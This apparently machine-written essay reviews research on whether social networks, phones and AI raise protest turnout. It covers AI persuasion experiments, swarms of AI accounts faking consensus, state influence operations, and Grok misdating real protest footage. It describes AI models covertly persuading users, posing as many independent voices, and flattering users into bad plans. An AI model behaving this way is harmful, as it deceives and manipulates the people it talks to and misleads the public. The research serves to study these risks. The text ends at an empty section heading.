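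Pavel Durov launched VK in 2006, soon after studying at Saint Petersburg State University, and first invited members through a student forum there. Those students' friends and relatives at home then tended to join early too. Cities that happened to send more students to the university in Durov's years therefore had more VK users in 2011, for reasons that had little to do with their politics. The researchers compared the number of students from each city in Durov's five-year cohort with the numbers in cohorts a few years older and younger. If cities that sent more students were simply richer or more interested in politics, the sizes of the other cohorts should also have predicted protest, but they didn't.

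The protests followed fraud in the parliamentary elections of December 2011. On the first weekend, 133 of the 625 cities studied (about 21%) had at least one protest. The researchers estimated that 10% more VK users in a city raised the probability of a protest by 4.6 percentage points and the number of protesters by 19%. VK use had an effect only above a critical number of users, which is different from a tipping point in the number of protesters.

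Several checks support the result. Cities with more VK users in 2011 had not been more prone to protest in the last years of the Soviet Union, in the labour disputes of 1997–2002 or in the social protests of 2005. The researchers later found a mistake in two control variables and corrected it in an *Online Corrigendum* (Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova, 2023). Their summary of the work, *Social media and protest participation* (2023), reports that the findings hold after the correction.

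VK could have brought people out to protest by spreading news of grievances, by helping with logistics, or by showing people who else was going. There is fairly strong evidence that spreading news of grievances was not the main cause. VK made people more favourable to the government and raised the government's share of the vote in 2008, 2011 and 2012. Weeks before the 2011 election, people in cities with more VK users were also less likely to say they were ready to protest. News of the fraud came later and might still have angered a minority. But people discussed the fraud on both VK and Facebook, so if news mattered most, it should have made little difference which network they used. For a given total number of users, cities whose users were more divided between the two networks had fewer protesters. That fits coordination, which works best when everyone is on the same network, although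 the difference was statistically significant only in larger cities.

It is much harder to tell whether VK raised turnout by helping with logistics or by showing people who else was going. Activists set up VK communities for almost every city that had a protest, and members could both exchange practical details and see that others had joined. Both explanations predict that a divided user base would reduce turnout, and Enikolopov and colleagues accept that peer pressure and concern for one's image may have contributed. Lower stated readiness to protest beforehand, followed by more protest, resembles the behaviour of the Hong Kong students whose friendships had changed after one march.

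### Mobile phones in Africa

Text messages and calls can have some of the same effects without a social network. In *Liberation Technology*, Manacorda and Tesei (2020) combined maps of mobile phone coverage across Africa from 1998 to 2012 with records of where protests occurred and surveys of who took part. Phones increased mobilization, but only during economic downturns, when people had more to complain about and less to lose by taking time to protest. In an earlier version of the paper, the estimates were, if anything, larger when Manacorda and Tesei used differences in coverage trends between areas to isolate the effect of phones.

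The paper explains this with a network model in which people have incomplete information and their choices are strategic complements, meaning that each person is more willing to protest when they expect others to. In this model, phones could increase protest during a downturn by telling people how bad things are elsewhere and by making each person's decision more responsive to other people's. The pattern fits the model, but it also fits a simpler explanation, that phones help with logistics and people have little to organize about in good years. It therefore doesn't establish that protesters' choices were strategic complements. The Hong Kong experiment tested for this directly and did not find it.

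The two studies cover different technologies, countries and kinds of protest, so neither replicates the other, but both found that better communication can raise participation. In the Russian study, the effect worked mostly through coordination after a sudden scandal, while in the African one it appeared and disappeared with the state of the economy. In threshold terms, a scandal or a recession may move many people close to the point of joining, and a phone network then helps them find one another. Without such a shock, there may be nobody close enough to joining for the network to connect.

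### How much of this applies to AI?

The VK findings show that a technology can bring people onto the streets without turning them against the government. If AI made it easier for people who were already dissatisfied to find a march, arrange transport or agree on a plan, turnout could rise while opinion polls showed no change. The African findings suggest that easier coordination may do little where few people have a pressing grievance. Enikolopov and colleagues also warn that, although the Russian authorities had no time to prepare for the 2011 protests, other governments could censor calls for collective action or manipulate what people see online.

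The size of these effects is a poor guide to the size of AI's effect. Both studies compared places that had more of a new technology with places that had less. Most people who use AI already have phones and group chats, so any improvement in logistics starts from a much higher base. The studies also measured the effect of having a whole communication network available, often for years, which isn't comparable to the effect of a single conversation with an AI.

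VK also linked people to one another, so a user who saw five friends say they would march had five sources, each planning to take a risk. Someone who asks a chatbot about the same march gains no new link to anyone. If a million people ask the same chatbot, it becomes a hub with a million spokes, and Centola and Macy found that complex contagion spreads through such a network only if the hub can persuade people by itself. Private answers also don't create common knowledge. The history of phones and VK doesn't show whether people would give an AI's encouragement as much weight as a friend's, as much as a stranger's, or none.

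The precedent fits better when AI is used to connect people. A system that sent a personal message to each of twenty residents of a street would give each of them only one source, whereas putting them in a group chat would let them hear from one another and see who else had promised to come.

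## Can a conversation with an AI move people to act?

A chatbot might persuade people to act even though, unlike VK, it does not connect them with new allies. Many experiments show that AI can change political opinions, but we can infer little about turnout from them because changes in opinion do not always match changes in protest. VK increased protest in Russia while making people more favourable to their government. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, measured what people did after talking to an AI.

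### Seven minutes and a petition

Two experiments included 14,779 adults in the UK. Each participant was randomly assigned one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, voting reform and the treatment of pigs, and then texted with an AI model for about seven minutes. For about 80% of participants, the model was instructed to get them to sign without revealing that aim. With the rest, it discussed a neutral subject such as recycling. Participants could then sign by giving their name and email address and agreeing to receive updates from the organization behind the petition. Those who started this process but didn't finish were not counted as having signed.

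In the first experiment, in September 2025, the persuasive conversations raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points, or about one extra signature for every eight conversations. In the second, in March 2026, they raised it by 19.7 points, or about one for every five. The researchers also changed the persuasion strategies and two of the petitions between the experiments, so the difference doesn't show that AI became more persuasive. Both effects match or exceed many of those in earlier petition experiments, including some that used face-to-face canvassing.

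*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports more mixed results from tests of a Google model on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. The part on public policy compared chatting with the AI to reading one-sided information cards, which are harder to beat than a chat about recycling. The AI made people more willing to sign a petition but didn't significantly increase donations to a group campaigning on the issue. (The petition and the group were fictitious, but participants thought they were real.) Telling the AI to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt, raised the share of replies containing them from 8.8% to 30.3% but didn't make it detectably more effective on policy. People in India responded very differently from people in the other two countries, so results from British volunteers may not hold elsewhere.

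### The people who already agreed

Hackenburg and colleagues found no sign that the AI conversations that changed the most minds also produced the most signatures. If people signed because the AI had won them over to the cause, the two effects should have risen together. The first experiment tested 15 versions of the persuasive conversation, using five models with three kinds of instructions each. Across those versions, the correlation between the effect on support for the petition and the effect on signing was 0.05. Across the eight persuasion strategies in the second experiment, it was 0.18.

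These correlations compare the few versions of a conversation that were tested, not individual people. With only eight strategies, a correlation of 0.18 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. The results for fact-heavy conversations are more convincing. In the first experiment, fact-heavy conversations about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, against 0.07 for other conversations, yet both raised signing by 12 to 13 points. In the second experiment, the same approach changed attitudes the most of the eight but raised signing the least, by 16.2 points. The most effective approach for signing, which let the model choose among all the others, raised it by 23.7 points.

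The researchers also separated people who already supported a petition from everyone else. The conversations changed attitudes mostly among people who did not yet agree, but prompted action mostly among existing supporters. This analysis was exploratory and needs repeating, though another experiment found a similar pattern in attitudes. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes an experiment by Lin and colleagues in which chatbots argued for one of the candidates in the 2024 US presidential election. The chatbots moved preferences by two to three points on a 100-point scale, and moved a candidate's opponents more than existing supporters. Supporters have less room to move on such a scale, but Hackenburg and colleagues checked for this and concluded that it did not explain their own result.

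In threshold models, supporters who haven't acted matter most. They already agree with the cause, but their thresholds, doubts or inertia keep them at home. If an AI mostly moves these people, turnout could rise without anyone changing their mind, so polls could stay flat. The effect would also be limited by the number of such supporters. In Wiedermann and colleagues' version of the equation, r(t+1) = a + cF(r(t)), such an AI would shift people from c, the share who might act, to a, the share who certainly will, with little effect on the share who never will.

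### Against debaters and fundraisers

Human organizers have always tried to talk sympathizers into acting, so it matters whether AI does it better. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the policy issues, spent about eight paid hours researching them and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They and the AI models then tried to change the views of UK adults in typed conversations. Participants did not learn whether their partner was human.

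The debaters shifted opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, 4.6 points less than the AI models did. Forty-three of the debaters came back and spent another eight hours with a coaching tool, which let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. Afterwards, they still shifted opinions by 4.1 points less than the AI did.

The AI's replies normally averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, give or take 1.7, and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across all the human and AI persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasion well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants mostly could not tell which claims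 were false.

The AI seems to have won by supplying more material rather than through any special insight into people. The result is harder to extend to conversations on a doorstep or in a union hall, because the debaters were composing about 34 words a minute and people talk several times faster. An earlier study, *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), found no detectable difference between chatbot and human persuasion on immigration.

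The debaters were trying to change opinions. To test action, Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 18 canvassers from a company that had spent seven years raising money for Save the Children. After a typed conversation with a canvasser or an AI, participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral chat, talking to a canvasser raised the average gift by 6.6p, and talking to the AI raised it by 21.3p.

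The experiment did not include a slowed-down AI, so nobody knows whether speed explains the AI's success at fundraising. The petition results give some reason to doubt that it does, since facts about an issue did the least to produce signatures. But the fundraising AI focused on facts about what a donation would achieve.

### How much does tailoring add?

Tailoring an AI's arguments to each person, a common fear, added little to their persuasive effect in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025). Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested personalization as part of three experiments with 76,977 people, 19 models and 707 political issues. In some conversations, the model knew the person's starting opinion and their reasons for it. In others, they used models trained on data that also included age, gender, party and other characteristics. Without personalization,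 a conversation moved opinions by 8.5 points. Personalization added 0.43 points on average, and no personalization method added more than one point. Telling a model to supply facts and evidence added 2.3 points over a basic instruction to be persuasive.

*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found, in experiments with about 3,700 Americans, that a single generic message about immigration or schools moved opinions about as much as one tailored to the reader. Most effects were between 2.5 and 4 points. The experiments could reliably detect only differences of about two points or more, so they don't rule out a half-point gain from tailoring.

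The two studies differ on whether a conversation persuades people more than a single message. Argyle and colleagues found that six rounds of discussion did no better than one message, while Hackenburg and colleagues found conversation 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message. Hackenburg and colleagues' later study used newer models, and its results suggest that conversation helps by letting the AI supply more information. In one of Argyle and colleagues' two types of conversation, the AI mostly asked questions and offered no new arguments, and this was often the least effective approach they tried.

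Newer work has not settled the matter. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) reviews studies on both sides, including one in which GPT-4 outperformed human debaters when it had demographic information about its opponent. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) is more relevant to action because it measured donations. Personalized appeals raised more than generic ones in only one of its two studies. Appeals tailored to the wrong sort of person did worse than generic ones in both, so an organizer with bad data could do better with a generic appeal.

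Tailoring adds about half a percentage point to a good generic message's effect on opinions, but there is too little evidence to estimate how much it adds for actions. All these tests were brief, and people may treat a system differently when it has months of information about them. In *Tailored to you* (2026), 992 people asked a model for advice every day for five days, and those with personalized models came to differ from the other participants in how they sought advice and shared information. The study did not test whether they became easier to persuade.

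### How long does it last?

Changes of opinion fade, but not immediately:

| What changed | Time since the conversation | Share of the effect left | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference between US presidential candidates | 1 month | about a third | Vargiu and Nai |
| Opinions on UK policies | 1 month | 36–42% | Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) |
| Opinions on immigration | 5 weeks | 57% | *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* |
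| Opinions on UK policies | 5–10 months | 14% | Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) |
| Donations to a charity | about 4.5 months | none detectable | Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) |

The donation result matters most here. When the researchers offered the same people a new £1 bonus, those who had talked to the AI did not give detectably more than the others, which suggests that one conversation did not make donating a habit.

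A conversation with an AI on the eve of a march would only need to influence someone for a day. A movement like Leipzig's would need people to keep coming, but attending the first march might itself lead them to return. Friendships made there could keep them involved long after the conversation's effect had worn off, as friendships seem to have done for the Hong Kong students who marched again a year later. The Hong Kong effect depended on many course-mates receiving the offer together, so an AI that persuaded scattered individuals might not produce it.

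### When nobody pays people to listen

Participants in these experiments earned money for paying attention. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tried to get closer to everyday use in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They recruited 3,160 US voters to use a custom-built chatbot for ordinary tasks. After four weeks, the chatbot spent eight weeks arguing against some users' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used an unmodified chatbot and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income in the final survey.

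Eight weeks of covert arguing by a chatbot moved users' opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while one open conversation moved them by 0.36. On whether to pay everyone $1,500 a month, these effects are equivalent to shifts of about 1 and 21 percentage points. Four in ten users in the covert group never encountered the argument, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings for it. Among those who did, the estimated effect was still only 0.068 standard deviations, probably because a passing mention is much weaker than a sustained discussion. Real-world effects could be even smaller, since these users were paid to use the chatbot.

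This is strong evidence that a company could not quietly talk its users into a new opinion. It is weaker evidence about mobilization, because the chatbot was arguing with people who disagreed, in conversations about something else. A movement trying to mobilize its own sympathizers could write to them openly, and its difficulty would be getting them to reply. Messages may have little effect when people are free to ignore them. Northeastern Global News' *Political texts can boost voter turnout but only slightly study finds* reports that text messages raised turnout in the 2018 US midterm elections by 0.25 percentage points, or 2.5 extra voters per thousand people. Those messages did not come from a conversational AI, and voting takes more effort than signing a petition, so only part of the gap between 0.25 points and 12.8 reflects the captive audience.

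People also dislike the idea of such outreach. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, asked 3,600 people in the US and the UK to imagine that a campaign wanted to discuss an issue they cared about. On seven-point scales, people rated the threat to their freedom 0.8 to 0.9 points higher when the campaign openly meant to persuade rather than inform them. When they would be talking to an AI chatbot instead of a human, they rated the contact nearly 0.6 points less acceptable and the organization about half a point worse, but the chatbot made no detectable difference to their willingness to take part. The imaginary campaign always disagreed with them, so the penalty might be smaller for a movement they already support.

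Knowing about the persuasion attempt also weakens its effect. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, briefly warned some participants that AI may be instructed to persuade and may present information selectively. The warning cut the change in their beliefs by 48% but did not eliminate it. Velez and colleagues likewise found that people readily recognized the open conversation as an attempt to persuade them and still changed their beliefs. Hiding the attempt has a drawback too, since users of the covert chatbot were slightly more likely to find it biased and less willing to keep using it. A warning might do less to stop a supporter from signing a petition, because she has no contrary opinion to defend, but these experiments measured only beliefs.

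### From a petition to the street

No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured whether a conversation with an AI gets people to attend a protest or makes them willing to risk arrest or injury. The petition results are the closest evidence, but protests differ from petitions in several ways that matter in threshold models.

Protesting takes more sacrifice than signing a petition. The first petition experiment included a tedious task in which participants could click up to 100 times to earn 3p per click for the organization. Talking to the AI added an average of 2.3 clicks, but the effect was not statistically significant when the child poverty petition was excluded. The larger effect on gifts to Save the Children shows that AI can move people to give something up, but participants could give at most £1.

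A protest also takes place some time after the conversation, and in a different place. People saw the petition moments after the conversation, when they were already at a screen. A marcher has to remember the date, travel and not change her mind. Most of the Hong Kong students who planned to join the 2016 march didn't go. If an AI strengthened people's intention to protest, most of that effect could likewise be lost before the day of the march.

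In Tullock's formula, p₂V − C, the cost C is close to zero for signing a British petition but may be the largest term for joining a dangerous protest. A conversation can change how much risk a person will accept or thinks she faces, but it can't make the police less likely to arrest her. Nobody has measured how far people will follow an AI's encouragement when acting is dangerous.

Finally, a signature on a petition counts whether or not the neighbours sign, and signing carries no risk of being left alone at a protest. Most people's thresholds for signing may be near zero, in which case these experiments reveal little about people who wait for others. Talking to an AI might make the woman with a threshold of 499 keener and lower her threshold to 400, but she would still stay at home unless she expected at least 400 others to turn out.

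It is hard to predict a mass campaign's effect from the petition experiments because people react to what others do. Each participant in the experiments decided alone, without knowing how many others the AI had persuaded. In a mass campaign, people would see or guess that turnout was rising. That could shrink the campaign's effect, as the German climate-strike experiment suggests, or enlarge it if a growing crowd drew them in.

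The evidence supports, at most, a reasonable guess that AI could increase attendance at a safe, legal march among sympathizers who agree to talk to it. It offers almost no guidance about riots or revolts. Researchers could test the guess by offering such conversations to a random half of a movement's supporters before a lawful march and recording who turned up. If 3% would have gone anyway, as in Hong Kong, reliably detecting a rise to 4% would take about 5,300 people in each half, fewer in total than Hackenburg and colleagues recruited for their petitions.

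## Can AI change how many others people expect to join?

An AI could bring the woman with a threshold of 499 onto the street just by convincing her that 600 people were already there. She would care no more about the cause than before, and her answers to an opinion poll would not change.

Granovetter's equation needs one extra term to cover this. If everyone overestimates the share taking part by e, then

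r(t+1) = F(r(t) + e),

which has the same effect as lowering every threshold by e. In the crowd of 100 with a standard deviation of 12, about four people riot and the rest stay out. If everyone there always saw one rioter too many, participation would climb, slowly at first, to nearly 100. That crowd is unusually close to tipping, though. With a standard deviation of 10, everyone would have to imagine four extra rioters.

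### One operator, many voices

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, argue that AI could create such false impressions on purpose. They describe "swarms" of AI agents that have lasting identities and memories and pursue a shared goal while varying what they write. These agents adapt to people's reactions, need little human supervision and can work across several platforms. Older networks of fake accounts tended to post similar things at similar times, which made them easier to spot. A swarm could spread the same view in largely unrelated communities, so that very different people seem to have reached it independently. The result would be synthetic consensus, a false appearance of widespread agreement produced by accounts that one operator controls.

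Complex contagion, in which people adopt a behavior only after several sources reinforce it, helps explain why this might work. A single chatbot is only one source for each person it talks to, but one operator can use a swarm of chatbots to pose as twenty different people.

Much of the article is a forecast, and Schroeder and colleagues call the harms they describe "conditional claims". They cite deepfakes in the 2024 election campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States, and laboratory studies in which language models changed people's beliefs. But the one large operation whose effects they cite, the Russian Internet Research Agency's 2016 Twitter campaign, had no detectable influence on opinions or turnout. Just 1% of users saw 70% of its content. They suggest that AI could overcome the limits that cost and speed place on a human workforce, though they don't blame the result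 entirely on technical shortcomings.

The paper's most relevant claim about mobilization is that swarms "may tip norms into action", and it cites Centola's naming-game experiment as evidence. If the experiment's 25% tipping point applied to mobilization, a swarm would have to supply about a quarter of the voices a person listens to. The experiment's players were also paid for going along with others, whereas that person would not be.

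There is more evidence about what swarms of AI agents can do than about their effects. Ballon (2026), in *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns*, reports that AI agents can now coordinate a campaign without human direction. But *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), published in October, still lists perceived consensus and political participation among the outcomes researchers should test.

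### Do fake voices change what people think others think?

Fake comments can mislead readers about public opinion even without AI. Zerback and Töpfl (2021), in *Forged Examples as Disinformation*, found that a few forged comments were enough to bias readers' impressions in the direction the forger intended. They also tested three kinds of advance warning. Only the one that rebutted the same arguments readers would later see gave any protection, and the protection soon wore off. Dolan (2019), in *Comment threads can influence climate change attitudes by altering perceived consensus*, describes research in which comments changed how much agreement readers perceived, which could affect their own beliefs.

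Lee and Lee (2026), in *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, put 127 people into group chats with three AI agents. When all three agents disagreed with a participant about a factual statement, opinions moved further and faster than when only one did. On questions of value, the shifts were smaller and less consistent. The size of a march is a factual question, so several AI agents that agree might change people's estimates of turnout more easily than their convictions, but the experiment did not include questions about crowds. Some participants noticed that the agents sounded repetitive or scripted, suspected coordinated pressure, and held to their original view more firmly.

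*Evidence of complex contagion of information in social media* (Mønsted, Sapieżyński and colleagues, 2017) tested whether people on Twitter are influenced by how many different accounts they see using a hashtag. The researchers ran 39 automated accounts that looked human at a glance and had about 25,000 followers between them. The accounts introduced eight new hashtags, including one encouraging flu vaccination, and the researchers recorded who repeated them. They compared two explanations. In the first, every sighting has the same small chance ρ of persuading someone, so the probability of a retweet after k sightings is 1 − (1 − ρ)ᵏ. In the second, the probability depends on how many different accounts the person has seen using the hashtag, and rises steeply near a threshold number.

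The second explanation fitted much better. This result is the closest thing to direct evidence that one operator can exploit complex contagion by controlling several accounts. However, the researchers did not randomly assign people to follow one bot or five, and people who follow many strangers may also be more willing to retweet them. Repeating a cheerful hashtag is also very different from joining a riot.

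The number of supporters alone can also affect political action. Margetts, John and colleagues (2011), in *Social information and political participation on the internet*, told people how many others had already supported a cause and then let them sign petitions and donate. The effect varied with the number and was strongest above one million, so a false total might need to be very large to matter, at least for petitions.

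AI could also distort perceived support by rewriting real people's posts, even without fake accounts. In an example from *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026), a language model turned a post that mocked alarm about Arctic ice and called climate change a hoax into a call for climate action. The post's score for acknowledging climate change rose from 0.21 to 0.97 on a scale from 0 to 1. The Oxford Internet Institute reports simulations in which much subtler biases in individual posts accumulated and gradually shifted opinion across a social network. If a popular writing tool made angry posts sound milder, people would underestimate how many of their neighbours were angry. This would resemble Kuran's preference falsification, except that nobody would have chosen to hide their views.

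### What documented operations have achieved

OpenAI regularly bans accounts that use its models for covert influence campaigns, and rates each campaign's impact from 1 to 6. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (2026), few score above 2. In October 2026, OpenAI rated a Russian campaign 5 and an Iranian one 4, the first operations it had reported as high-impact.

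Three earlier campaigns are useful for comparison. Blog Watch's *OpenAI cracks down on AI-Generated Propaganda in the Philippines* describes an attempt to fake popular support in comment sections. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* gives follower counts for the news brand Newstop Africa. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations* covers IBI, a Russia-linked think tank.

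| Campaign | Main method | Reach | Rating | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philippine comments | Comments from mostly blank profiles | Very few likes, replies or shares | 2 | Blog Watch |
| Newstop Africa | Fake news brand with an AI newsreader | 172 followers on X; no post with more than four retweets | 3 (in 2024) | OpenAI |
| IBI | Think tank promoting an index that praised Russia | Few views for most posts | Low 3 | Council on Foreign Relations |
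| Iranian campaign | Seven fake journalists | Almost 100 articles in about a dozen outlets | 4 | CyberScoop |
| Russian campaign | Fake research centre, forged documents and audio | Fact-checks and official denials | 5 | CyberScoop |

The Philippine campaign comes closest to synthetic consensus, and it achieved almost nothing. The Iranian campaign also tried mass commenting, but Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that those comments attracted few likes, views or replies. Its fake journalists did better by getting articles into real publications, one of which had nearly two million Facebook followers. The Russian research centre employed people in Latin America who produced most of its published material and apparently didn't know whom they were working for. The Iranian and Russian campaigns succeeded mainly by borrowing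 credibility from real people and institutions. OpenAI remarked that they closely resembled complex operations from before AI, with some of the work made easier.

During anti-government demonstrations in Bolivia in May 2026, the Russian campaign's operators released fake audio of a water company employee claiming that the government was about to declare a state of emergency and cut off water to La Paz. The government issued a denial, so the recording had evidently spread. It could have made people angrier or more afraid, but it contained no information about how many others would march. There is no evidence about whether it changed turnout.

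These ratings are limited evidence because OpenAI can only rate the campaigns it catches, and the best-hidden ones may also be the most effective. Likes and shares don't count people who read a comment and move on, and the readers in Zerback and Töpfl's study were misled without having to share anything. But comments that hardly anyone sees can't create an impression of mass support.

### Fake crowds and doubted crowds

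A picture of a packed street suggests high turnout more directly than any comment. On 18 October 2025, millions of Americans joined the "No Kings" protests against President Donald Trump. A video posted that day supposedly showed a sister protest in Britain. Briceño (2025), in *Video that supposedly shows ‘No Kings’ protest in the United Kingdom*, found that it carried the watermark of Veo, Google's video generator. PolitiFact reported that the TikTok account it came from had also shared an AI-generated Philadelphia crowd in June, and posted a nearly identical video of Washington the day after the British one. Real protests had taken place in England, but PolitiFact found no footage of any that resembled the video.

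The British video appeared on the day of the march, so it had little time to draw anyone to that event. It would more plausibly affect the next one, if viewers came to expect larger crowds. People can also be misled about a protest without AI. An article in the AI Incident Database describes a senator reposting 2020 footage of burning cars as if it were current. It also describes a viral photograph of bricks supposedly intended for "Democrat militants". The photograph came from a Malaysian building supplier.

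Chatbots can make people doubt that a real crowd gathered. MSNBC aired aerial footage of the Boston "No Kings" rally, which organizers estimated drew 125,000 people. When users asked X's chatbot, Grok, about the footage, it wrongly answered that the video was from 2017. *Grok inspired Misinformation reveals a premature dependence on “fact Checking AI”* traces part of the mistake to a proposed Community Note, a user-written correction that had not passed X's checks. Senator Ted Cruz then accused Democrats of dishonestly circulating old video. Jacobson and Tuquero (2025), in *Ted Cruz said MSNBC footage was from 2017*, confirmed that the footage was real and that five local television stations had shown similar views. BBC Verify, quoted by Primetimer, reached the same conclusion. Grok later corrected itself, according to an NBC10 Boston report quoted by Colorado Pols, but by then posts making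 the accusation had attracted thousands of likes and shares.

The error affected protests on both sides of politics. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, reports that Grok also misdated police video of the right-wing "Unite the Kingdom" rally in London, attributing it to a 2020 anti-lockdown protest. In both cases, people who trusted the chatbot would have underestimated a real crowd. Nobody appears to have measured whether this affected attendance at later protests.

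People can also dismiss a real crowd by saying that AI made it. In August 2024, Trump claimed that Kamala Harris's campaign had used AI to fake a crowd at Detroit's airport, although thousands of people had been there and many had filmed it. People may readily believe such claims. Yan, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to social bots amplifies perceptual biases and regulation propensity*, found that people overestimated how common bots were before encountering any, and overestimated more afterward. A movement with real support could therefore struggle to prove it, even if nobody had faked anything.

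### Southport, summer 2024

The riots that followed a knife attack in Southport, in north-west England, show how much false information can do with little help from AI. On 29 July 2024, a 17-year-old killed three girls at a children's dance class. Within hours, social media posts gave the attacker a false name and described him as an asylum seeker who had recently arrived by boat. The police said the name was wrong and that he was born in Cardiff. A crowd still attacked officers outside a Southport mosque on the evening of 30 July.

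This false claim was about the killer, so it first affected people's willingness to join. Posts giving times and places helped them coordinate, and footage of each riot showed people elsewhere that others were prepared to act. Correcting the claim did not stop the rioting. A judge allowed the media to name the real attacker on 1 August, and the worst weekend of rioting came after that, including an attack on a hotel housing asylum seekers near Rotherham. By then the riots were news, so anyone waiting to see whether others would join could see that they had.

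The police inspectorate for England and Wales later found no compelling evidence that any particular group had planned and coordinated the disorder. It attributed the disorder more to disaffected individuals and the influencers who incited them. Some participants had strong views about immigration, while others seem to have come for excitement or the chance to loot. This mixture is consistent with Granovetter's model, in which people differ in how many others must join before they do.

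AI-generated images circulated during the riots, including one of knife-carrying men in Muslim dress outside Parliament, but there is no good evidence that the images led anyone to take part. People could also invent and repeat a false name without AI. X's automated recommendations probably mattered more. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism, reported that X promoted the false name to users as a trending topic.

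Perceived turnout mattered most clearly on 7 August. A list of immigration lawyers' offices and advice centres, with a call to gather outside them that evening, had spread from the messaging app Telegram. Police prepared for more than 100 gatherings, and shops closed early. Very few anti-immigration protesters appeared, but thousands of counter-protesters filled streets in Walthamstow, Brighton, Bristol and other places.

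The list led many people to expect a large hostile turnout, and it seems to have mobilized counter-demonstrators. In Hager and colleagues' experiment on German rallies, by contrast, neither side reacted much to forecasts of its opponents' turnout. The English list also named specific places under threat, which may have given people a stronger reason to come. It is harder to say why the expected hostile crowds stayed away. The list may have exaggerated their intentions from the start, but the thousands of riot police on duty, the prison sentences courts had begun to hand out, and the large counter-demonstrations may also have deterred some people.

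### When people arrive and look around

A false report of a crowd can start a real riot if enough people believe it before anyone can see that the street is empty. If everyone in the crowd with a standard deviation of 12 hears beforehand that 20 people are rioting, about 34 turn up, because that many have thresholds of 20 or lower. The riot is then bigger than the one reported, and it grows to include nearly everyone. If the rumour is of eight rioters instead, about eight turn up, just short of the tipping point, and the number falls back to four.

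The number of people who hear a false rumour matters as much as how far it exaggerates turnout. If only one person in ten hears the rumour of 20, about five turn up and the riot again subsides. Most of the operations that OpenAI has documented reached far less than a tenth of the people they might have hoped to influence. A platform's own chatbot or recommendation system could reach many more, so its unintentional errors deserve as much attention as foreign propaganda.

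Exaggerating expected turnout can also damage the movement it is meant to help. If people judge a march against what they expected, as Lohmann argued, an inflated forecast can make a large crowd look like a failure. People who have arrived at an empty square may also distrust the next announcement, even if it is true.

A believable forecast of a large crowd can keep people at home, as it did in Hong Kong, but news that friends are going may draw them out. AI personas that spent months in an online community might come to seem like friends, but nobody has tested whether their promises to attend would have the same effect. If they did, people would arrive expecting to meet personas that could not attend.

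## Can AI agents organize people into collective action?

AI agents could do much of the work of organizing a march, though they can't attend one. That work includes finding sympathizers, answering their questions, matching them to jobs, setting a time and place, sending reminders, and making a new plan when the first one fails. Olson's free-rider problem is worst for the people who start this work, because they take on the most effort and risk when they can expect the fewest others to join them. If an agent could do the work for a few dollars, a movement would need fewer such people.

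### What activists use agents for

In *How AI Agents Are Empowering Human-Rights Defenders* (Journal of Democracy, 2026), Alex Gladstein of the Human Rights Foundation argues that AI agents let small groups of dissidents create complex products and programmes for $10 or $100 instead of $10,000 or $100,000. He dates the change to January 2026, when OpenClaw, free software that turns a language model into a personal assistant able to carry out tasks, became popular. He describes agents helping with research, planning and office work, but not organizing a protest. He is also promoting his own foundation's "Agent Camp", which teaches human-rights defenders to use these tools.

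*AI for Democracy Movements* (Chenoweth, Cebul and Lian, 2026) summarizes a workshop of organizers, technologists and social scientists that dealt more directly with turnout. (Chenoweth also made the observation behind the 3.5% rule.) Chatbots can adapt a call to action to a person's replies and contact her later to help her follow through on her plans. This makes it easier for a sympathizer to find out what is planned and reduces the chance that she forgets to go. Organizers who had used chatbots were surprised that many people responded well even when they knew they were talking to a machine. However, these are organizers' impressions, and nobody seems to have measured how many more people turn up.

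Activists also ask chatbots for advice. Guevara's *Using AI Now to Improve Movements’ Effectiveness* shows activists how to use public AI tools, many of them free, in their daily work. Hibbard's *Resistance.ai* (2026) proposes putting a nonviolence adviser in everyone's pocket and includes instructions for building one. The hope is that activists who learn about nonviolent action will make better strategic choices, and a chatbot can teach many more people than a training course. First-time protesters could also ask it questions they would be embarrassed to ask an organizer.

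Chenoweth and colleagues warn that language models invent facts, may have little information about local conditions and tend to agree with the user. An organizer may therefore get a model's approval for a bad plan, which could get people killed in a dangerous protest.

### Two parties in San Francisco

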